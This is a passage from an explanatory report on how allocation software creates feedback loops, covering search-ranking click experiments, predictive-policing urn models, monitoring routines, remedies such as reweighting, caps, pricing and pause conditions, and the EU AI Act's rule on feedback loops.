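To estimate the effect on a whole population from effects on individuals, researchers have to assume that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. That is reasonable for search ads but much less so for videos that friends send each other. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the measure to flag markets that deserve a closer look, but a high figure is not evidence of harm.

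### Experiments on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured position effects on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They wrote a browser extension that takes about 40 milliseconds to rearrange a page of search results before the user sees it. They recruited 85 people, who searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. For each Google search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide ads or shopping boxes, or combine hiding with a swap. The researchers ignored each person's first four days, in case knowing about the study affected their behaviour, and analysed 45,625 clicks.

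On Google, the top result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, a relative loss of about 44%. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, the ads and boxes above the results and a drop of one place together cut the top result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so the click records would have seemed to support any of the orders tested. The bike station's forecast has the same problem. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top spot than its replacements did there, so the usual ranking does reflect some real difference in relevance.

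These changes were chosen with a competition case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison sites down the results and displaying its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. One of those rivals might get 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those arriving while it is in the top two results. If a small rearrangement would take away about 53% of the clicks it gets in those positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. The 53% is a rough estimate that lowers the 66% loss, which comes from the 3.2% of clicks on pages with a shopping box, to allow for a smaller effect in second place.

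The researchers recruited participants by contacting them personally, so the sample may not be typical, although the Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The study also measures just one part of the feedback loop, the effect of position on clicks. The extension changed what 85 people saw but didn't change Google's algorithm, so the experiment can't show how retraining on those clicks would change later rankings.

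Longer experiments of this kind are possible but lose many participants. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an extension that could add and rearrange posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and kept a control group throughout. It was designed to study polarisation, not to measure performative power. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it on 10 January 2025. If a new ranking annoys some users into leaving, results from those who remain will make it look better than it is.

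### A monitoring routine

An organisation whose allocator is already running can't go back to a time before the loop, but it can start measuring now. For the bike-share operator, a reasonable routine would be:

1. **State the alternative.** The operator should write down which allocation it is comparing against, such as last year's delivery plan, and over what period. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose the baseline after seeing the results.
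2. **Keep the right records.** For each station and week, it should store the forecast, the bikes delivered, the trips and the model version, and note whether chance played any part in the delivery. It should also record when the station was empty.
3. **Find out what matters most.** She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, simulate a system and its surroundings under many different assumptions and rank the assumptions by their effect on long-run fairness. They designed the tool for systems that are still on the drawing board, but the same exercise would help an operator decide what to measure first. The simulation doesn't need to be accurate for this, as long as it covers the plausible range.
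4. **Vary a little, all the time.** Each week, the operator could pick half of 200 stations at random and send them 20 extra bikes from the depot. If trips at a station vary with a standard deviation of 30 for other reasons, one week gives an estimate of feedback strength that is accurate to about ±0.4. Sixteen weeks narrow that to ±0.1.
5. **Keep some stations apart.** A few districts should stay on the old plan for a year or more, with forecasts trained only on their own data. A comparison with the other districts will pick up slow effects, such as commuters selling their cars.
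6. **Check against an outside source.** Once a year, the operator could ask residents how often they wanted a bike and couldn't find one. If recorded trips are falling at a station while more people nearby report failed attempts, the forecasts are probably following the shortage down.
7. **Measure again after every big change.** A new model, a price cut or a redesigned app can all alter feedback strength. The operator should look at the whole range of the estimate and not just the middle. An estimate of 0.7 ± 0.4, for example, doesn't rule out a loop that never settles.

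## How to limit the loop

An organisation that finds strong feedback in its own records doesn't always need to act, because some of the demand it has created may be worth serving. To weaken the loop, it can correct the records before training the software on them, or let someone overrule the software. It can also change the software's goal, the rule that turns a forecast into an allocation, or the price users pay.

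### Correct the records

In the urn model of policing, an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, and ends up patrolling only B. If A gets a share *x* of the patrols, the average number of new records per day is:

A: *x* × 0.10

B: (1 − *x*) × 0.11

Ensign and colleagues add a second draw. After finding a crime, the officer draws another ball from the urn and adds the new record only if the ball has the other area's colour. A crime found in A therefore enters the records with probability 1 − *x*, and one found in B with probability *x*:

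A: *x* × 0.10 × (1 − *x*)

B: (1 − *x*) × 0.11 × *x*

Both lines now contain *x* × (1 − *x*), which cancels out when one is divided by the other. New records arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 however the officer's time is split:

| A's share of patrols | A's share of new records, uncorrected | A's share of new records, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 30% | 28.0% | 47.6% |
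| 10% | 9.2% | 47.6% |

Without the correction, A's share of new records is always slightly below its share of patrols, so that share keeps shrinking. The correction makes A's share of patrols move towards 47.6%, its true share of crime, whether it starts above or below that figure.

A police department can limit the loop without access to the software's code. In simulations of Oakland, Ensign and colleagues filtered the incidents before PredPol received them, using PredPol's predictions to set the chance of keeping each one. The patrol split was still noisy, but it then centered on the correct value.

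The filter's main drawback is that it discards so much data, about 81% of the crimes that officers discover if A gets 90% of the patrols. The department could instead keep every incident and divide it by the chance that police would patrol that area, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. But each crime found in B would then count nine times as much as one found in A, so a few chance finds in B could change the estimate a lot. The problem gets worse in a city with thousands of map squares, where most squares have only a tiny chance of a patrol.

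Neither version works for a square that has no chance of a patrol, because there are no discovered incidents to filter or reweight. PredPol's fixed list of top-ranked squares can leave some squares in this position.

Under-reporting also remains a problem. In the earlier example of two areas with equal crime but unequal reporting, the urn gave A a third of the patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, filtering the discoveries raises A's share to about 37%, still well below its half of the crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work when reporting is skewed. Correcting the skew would take data from an outside source, such as a survey of victims.

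Even a perfect correction only makes patrols proportional to crime, which may not be the right goal. Ensign and colleagues defend this goal with a special case in which there are exactly enough officers to stop every crime. If patrols deter burglary much better in one area than in another, a proportional split could prevent fewer crimes than a different split.

Requests between machines are easier to correct because the sender has the information needed to interpret them. A program can label each retry as a retry, and a shop can send its supplier its sales figures along with its order.

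### Reserve some of the resource

A department can keep every area in the data by dividing some patrols evenly or at random, regardless of the forecast. In the urn model, assigning 10% of patrols this way gives A about 32% of all patrols instead of none, and assigning 20% gives it about 41%. This stops the runaway, but A still gets less than its 47.6% because most records still come from patrols that followed earlier records.

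The department can remove the remaining distortion by estimating crime only from what officers find on the reserved patrols, but this leaves it with much less data. It would need about 7,500 reserved visits to each area before the gap between 10% and 11% was twice its standard error. In this example the uncertainty does little harm, since a department that couldn't tell the two areas apart would split its patrols about equally, which is nearly right. The larger drawback is that reserved patrols sometimes keep officers away from places where they would have prevented more crime.

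She and her colleagues provide indirect evidence that spreading patrols limits the loop. They simulated a city that sends police to the 50 map squares with the highest predicted crime, and measured how unevenly these hot spots were distributed across districts. Their measure of unevenness rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. It rose less when police discovered a larger share of crimes outside the hot spots. They varied this share from 20% to 50%, which explained 69% of the differences in how much unevenness grew.

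She and her colleagues suggest sending some officers outside the hot spots. However, they set the discovery rates directly and did not simulate moving officers. Moving them would presumably also reduce discovery inside the hot spots.

A *minimum service level* guarantees every place or group a fixed amount, such as 20 bikes a day for each station. It protects people from a bad forecast even if nobody finds the error. In the earlier example of an airline whose high-fare sales spiralled down, a rule to hold back at least 40 seats would have kept revenue from falling below 14,000 a flight, instead of letting it fall to 5,000.

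Choosing the minimum is difficult. Holding back all 60 seats would have earned 20,000, but the airline couldn't have learned that from its distorted records. If only ten customers had been willing to pay the high fare, a minimum of 40 would have left at least 30 seats empty. Minimums can also use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for places with greater need.

### Limit how fast the allocation changes

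A cap on change stops the allocator from raising or cutting supply by more than a set percentage per period. The table below applies a 10% weekly cap to two situations that both start with a supply of 100 units. The first is the earlier loop with a feedback strength of 1.2. The second has no feedback, but a disease outbreak has just doubled real need from 100 to 200.

| Weeks later | Runaway loop, supply without cap | Runaway loop, supply with cap | Outbreak, supply with cap | Outbreak, shortfall |
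|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 220 | 110 | 110 | 90 |
| 2 | 364 | 121 | 121 | 79 |
| 4 | 744 | 146 | 146 | 54 |
| 8 | 2,080 | 214 | 200 | 0 |

In the runaway loop, supply passes 1,000 units after 6 weeks without the cap and after 25 weeks with it. The cap gives managers 19 more weeks to notice the problem but doesn't stop the growth. Only a fixed ceiling, such as the spending limits that helped the ordering agents, would stop it.

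In the outbreak, an allocator without a cap would supply 200 units from week 1. With the cap, the shortfall lasts another seven weeks and totals about 356 units. The allocator can't distinguish the two situations from its demand signal alone, since both begin with a sudden rise. A sensible compromise is to let managers lift the cap when a source outside the loop, such as laboratory tests during an outbreak, confirms the need.

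*Slower updating* means moving only part of the way towards each new forecast. It reduces swings well, as in the earlier loop with a feedback strength *b* of −1.2, but it can't stop a runaway. If the allocator moves a fraction *s* of the way each time, every change in supply is 1 − *s* + *s* × *b* times the previous one. When *b* is 1.2, that multiplier is above 1 for any *s* above zero. Slower updating also doesn't reduce manufactured demand, since the loop still settles at 200 when *b* is 0.5.

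Slow reductions in capacity can also be expensive. The Amazon database that Tavori and colleagues tested cuts capacity only after use has stayed below a threshold for more than 15 minutes. This avoids needless switching, but they warn that after a burst of retries, customers may pay for excess capacity for hours or even days.

### Charge for the resource

With the remedies above, the allocator still serves whatever demand it records. Developers can instead change the software's goal, for example by penalising large predictions, or use context swapping to hide an incentive to influence people. An organisation can also change what the demand signal measures by charging for use.

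Suppose a bridge can carry 1,000 cars in the busiest hour, and making room for another car would cost £3 per crossing:

| Charge | Drivers who want to cross |
|---|---|
| Free | 1,400 |
| £2 | 1,000 |
| £3 | 800 |
| £4 | 600 |

While the bridge is free, there appears to be a shortage of 400 places. But the 400 drivers who would stop crossing if charged £2 value their crossings at less than £800 in total, and making room for them would cost £1,200. At a charge of £3, which covers the cost of extra room, only 800 drivers want to cross, so the existing bridge is big enough.

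Goodwin writes that transport prices usually don't cover a journey's full cost to society, including congestion, accidents and pollution, and that this biases estimates of what new capacity would achieve. He doubts that anyone can settle whether induced traffic is worth having by looking at roads alone, because the answer also depends on pricing and the alternatives to driving.

The main objection to charging is that what people will pay depends on their income as well as their need. A cleaner who will lose a job by arriving late may not cross if it costs £2, while a wealthy shopper pays £4 for a little convenience. The authority could give every resident some free crossings or spend the revenue on buses. However, it still can't tell how much someone values a free crossing, so generous allowances bring back part of the original problem. This objection rules out charging for emergency care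 or police patrols.

Charging also fails when the person or program making the decision doesn't respond to the price in time. Cloud customers already pay for computing, yet retries still caused waste in Tavori and colleagues' experiments. In one test, the cost of the program making the retries rose by up to 2,000%. They say cloud bills are complex and cost data often arrive late, so operators may not notice a surge until the charges have built up.

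Even when a price is well timed, a purchase shows only that the customer would pay at least that much. This is why the airline's sales of cheap seats hid the demand from customers who would have paid high fares.

### Choose the outcome before forecasting traffic

Suppose a council expects a new housing estate to send 600 cars an hour to a junction. Under "predict and provide", it builds a junction for 600 cars an hour. This makes driving easy, so 600 cars an hour arrive and the forecast comes true. The council could instead decide it wants no more than 400 cars an hour, build the junction for 400, and spend the savings on a bus route and safe paths to the shops. This breaks the loop because the traffic forecast no longer determines the capacity.

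England's planning rules have moved towards this second approach. *Promoting sustainable transport*, a chapter of the UK government's December 2024 National Planning Policy Framework, told planners to take a "vision-led approach" from the earliest stages. According to the official definition quoted in TransportXtra's *Vision-led should be led by a vision*, this means setting outcomes and providing the transport to deliver them, rather than "predicting future demand to provide capacity". The TCPA's *Sustainable Transport* (2025) reports that the Department for Transport and National Highways have updated their guidance on transport evidence for planning.

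The UK government replaced the framework on 17 August 2026, according to its *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system* (2026). Slater and Carr, of the planning consultancy Pegasus Group, write that the new version keeps the same core ideas and that the vision-led principles are still open to interpretation. The new rules apply to local plans and to decisions on proposed developments.

It's too early to know whether the new framework will reduce traffic. While it was still a draft, the Transport Planning Society pointed out that many adopted plans rely on evidence from "predict and provide" methods. The society warned of more appeals and inconsistent decisions unless the government explained how much weight that evidence should have. *NH sets out highways issues in vision-led planning advice to councils* (Stonham, 2026) reports that National Highways has since published its own advice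 on local plans.

This approach fails if the council builds the small junction but the bus service never starts. Residents then have to drive, and 600 cars queue at a junction designed for 400. *New planning rules could cut car dependency*, by the campaign group Transport Action Network, welcomes the framework but says the government must match it with investment in public transport, walking and cycling. An outcome-led plan can also be too optimistic, so the council should check actual traffic after the first few houses are occupied, while it can still change the later stages.

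### Give people the power to intervene

A human reviewer can catch errors that the software can't, such as an airline forecast of zero high-fare demand. But forecasts look accurate once the loop has settled, so the reviewer also needs an estimate of baseline demand and the share of records that came from the organisation's own decisions.

Reviewers may also simply follow the software. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for the EU's AI Act, describes a system that assesses whether an application for healthcare needs closer examination. The Commission classes it as high-risk even if a case handler decides whether to refer the application, because the software's assessment is still a decisive step.

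A *pause condition* is a rule, agreed in advance, for when part of the system must stop. RetryGuard, Tavori and colleagues' tool for controlling retries, uses one. It turns retries off only after the failure rate exceeds a threshold for several readings in a row, and turns them back on only after a similar run of low readings. New requests continue while retries are off, whereas a *circuit breaker*, a more common safeguard, can block both.

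The standard precautions are to space retries out or limit their rate, which assumes that failures will soon pass. During a long overload, spacing retries out doesn't help much because the service still has no spare capacity when they arrive. In tests, RetryGuard reduced the surge of retries by 98% compared with Amazon's retry policies.

Pausing retraining would usually make more sense for a bike-share operator than stopping deliveries. The operator could keep to its last approved delivery plan whenever the range of its feedback estimate includes 1, or when a survey shows unmet demand rising while recorded trips fall. False alarms would leave it with an outdated plan. A slow loop might never trigger the rule, and the approved plan could itself be a product of the loop.

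Public records let outsiders check the allocation. A useful record would include who received what, which version of the rule decided it, and how much of the demand data came from the allocator's own activity. Police would have to delay publishing patrol locations, since a live map would help burglars. Publishing the records achieves little unless somebody has the time and skill to examine them.

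### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after going on sale or into use (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must design these systems to eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or to reduce it "as far as possible". They must also make sure that "appropriate mitigation measures" deal with any such loops.

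The text doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable or which measures are enough. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it offline every month and releases a new version. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in the wider robustness rules that include this provision.

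The larger limitation is that many allocators aren't high-risk in the legal sense. The Commission's examples put similar-looking systems on different sides of the line:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Predicting whether a detained suspect will reoffend | Predicting burglary by neighbourhood; scheduling patrol shifts |
| Roads | Adjusting traffic lights to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing how traffic is managed |
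| Public services | Allocating home-care hours; ranking applicants for social housing; dispatching ambulances | Identifying people who need preventive care, if this doesn't affect their access to it |
| Networks and electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about shutting down a grid | Predicting network load or electricity demand |

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* explains that the rule on predicting offences covers risk assessments of individuals, not places. PredPol is one of the best-studied examples of a feedback loop, but a program like it would therefore fall outside Article 15(4) unless it also profiled people.

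The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers to guidelines still in draft, describes an even clearer case, software that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid and directly influences companies trading in the market. It says a fault could mislead those companies and affect the grid's stability, but doesn't class the software as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect.

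*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and set new dates for the high-risk rules, including Article 15(4). The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

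The amendments also let organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This permission doesn't require anyone to check for bias. It covers systems that aren't high-risk, so a police force could use it to check a neighbourhood crime map, subject to strict safeguards.

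For AI built into very large online platforms, the amending regulation treats the risk assessments and audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires as the starting point. Video recommenders are therefore more likely to face scrutiny under the Digital Services Act than under Article 15(4).

### Which remedy suits which route

The best remedy depends on how the allocation changes the demand signal. For example, reweighting records can't remove traffic that a new road has attracted, and a toll can't fix a gap in police data.

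| How allocation changes the signal | What to try first | Why it suits this case | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added capacity makes use cheaper or quicker | Charge for use, or choose the outcome before building | The extra use is real, so the remedy has to change behaviour or the decision to build | People in need can't afford the charge, or the promised alternative never arrives |
| The allocator records more where it looks | Reweight discovered cases and reserve some random allocation | These make up for places the allocator rarely checks | Some places get no checks at all, or their residents report less |
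| Exposure shapes what people choose | Reserve some random exposure, and don't reward the system for changing users | Unpopular items stay in the data, and training has less reason to steer people | Tastes changed before anyone measured them, or random items drive users away |
| Machines send orders and retries to each other | Label retries, share customers' actual purchases, cap spending and pause retries in long overloads | The receiver can separate customer demand from requests that software added | Firms won't share their sales data, or a cap blocks a real surge |
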